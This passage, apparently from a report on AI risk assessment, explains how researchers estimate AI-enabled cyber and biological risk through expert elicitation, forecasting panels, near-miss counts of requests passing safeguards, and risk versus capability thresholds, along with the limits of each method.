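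To estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, they split it into steps and estimated the chance of each step given that the previous one had worked. They first used threat reports and case studies to make these estimates for attackers without AI. Experts then estimated how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The experts assessed one scenario, for which each gave 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each. They then discussed and revised their answers. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists. A computer repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

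The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the simulated experts, whose estimates covered narrower ranges than the original data and so left out some of the most costly outcomes.

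They also compared human and simulated experts on the scenario that both had assessed. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%, and the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than ten times. Such gaps are likely because the total is the product of four terms. If one person's estimate of each term is twice another's, their totals will differ by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

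Treating the steps of an attack as independent is another source of error. If an attack has five steps and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the same skill decides all five, it could succeed 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models assume independence without good reason, since an AI model that writes malicious software well is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI's models partly avoid this problem by using each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded.

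### Checking the estimates

Researchers have no records of AI catastrophes to check their models against, as insurers do for floods, so they have tested parts of the method instead. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes an experiment in which the team gave one expert reviewer some falsified estimates. The reviewer objected to three of them. This shows that an expert can catch some wrong numbers, but not that the numbers nobody objected to were right.

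Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues, which found that experts had overestimated how much AI would help novices, can test a single step in the chain. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of such trials with the corresponding numbers in a risk model before adding the results to the model.

The estimates are probably weakest for the worst harms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incidents, whereas experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that never happened. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends expert judgement by noting that the US nuclear regulator uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. But nuclear experts have measured failure rates for pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable figures for the steps of a biological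 attack.

### Forecasting panels

Another approach is to ask a panel to estimate the probability of the catastrophe itself. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, some experts in the subject and others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled.

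Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's.

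The tournament's organisers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they found no correlation between the two. In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, participants concerned about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after discussing the question.

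Waiting won't settle this disagreement soon. A 20% risk spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.3% a year. The concerned group would therefore put the chance of ten years without a catastrophe at 97%, and the sceptics would put it above 99.9%. Ten such years would be almost no evidence for either side.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they could supply some of the missing data. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three safeguards, and in one year 200 requests get past the first, ten of those get past the second, and none gets past the third. A public database would show no harm, but the companies' records would show that ten requests had reached the last safeguard.

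Those records still don't show how well the third safeguard works. With ten requests and no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26%, which would allow an average of 2.6 harms a year. Testers can get a better estimate by attacking the safeguard directly. If they get through in 10 of 1,000 tries, the estimate is ten requests a year times 1%, or one harm every ten years. A single year without harm could not justify an estimate that low. But the estimate assumes that the attackers are no better than the testers, which is doubtful for people who have already got past two safeguards.

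According to Jackson and colleagues, near misses in AI are poorly documented. The workshop's participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral body set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. They wanted a similar system for AI, along with legal protection for companies that report a danger before they have fixed it. As with other incident data, a rise in reports could mean that staff had become more willing to file them.

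### Stating how much risk is acceptable

Even a good estimate of risk doesn't determine how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose that companies state the amount they will accept as a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company could set a limit, in percentage points, on how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

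They argue that a capability threshold, unlike a risk threshold, can be wrong because the capability turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also use the same units for different dangers, so a company could find that its hacking threshold allows ten times as many expected deaths as its biology threshold, and move one of them. If a company sets its limit before it assesses a model, it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

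Koessler and colleagues nevertheless recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions, because tests of a model are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk. It would then model how a capability could lead to harm and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed that level. Risk estimates would be one consideration among several in its decisions, and could be given more weight as they improve.

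Choosing the limit is difficult even in industries with long records. The acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. AI also has a baseline problem, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak scale. If each developer measures only the risk it adds beyond that of the models expected from its competitors, they could all behave recklessly while each reports a small increase.

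A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have a different assessor estimate each step, so that no assessor can easily steer the total. But separate assessors may miss the links between steps, which can make the total too low.

The most serious objection is that a probability not based on recorded incidents gives false precision. A figure of 0.01% looks like a measurement, and a board may treat it as one, even if another group of experts would have said 0.1%. Risk models also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of them give a lower bound on the risk. Comparing a lower bound with a safety limit can make a dangerous AI model look acceptable.

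Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, while words like "low" and "high" hide those disagreements. That is a good reason to publish the estimates with their ranges and assumptions, but it doesn't justify basing a release decision on whether an estimate falls just above or below a limit. Koessler and colleagues don't propose doing so.

Some decisions can be settled even when estimates vary widely. In the previous section's invented example, closer monitoring was justified above a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, blocking some useful answers above 2%, and stopping sales above 34%. Suppose one group of experts put the probability at 0.12% and another at 20%. Both groups should support the monitoring and oppose stopping sales. They would disagree only about blocking answers, so better evidence would be most useful for that decision.
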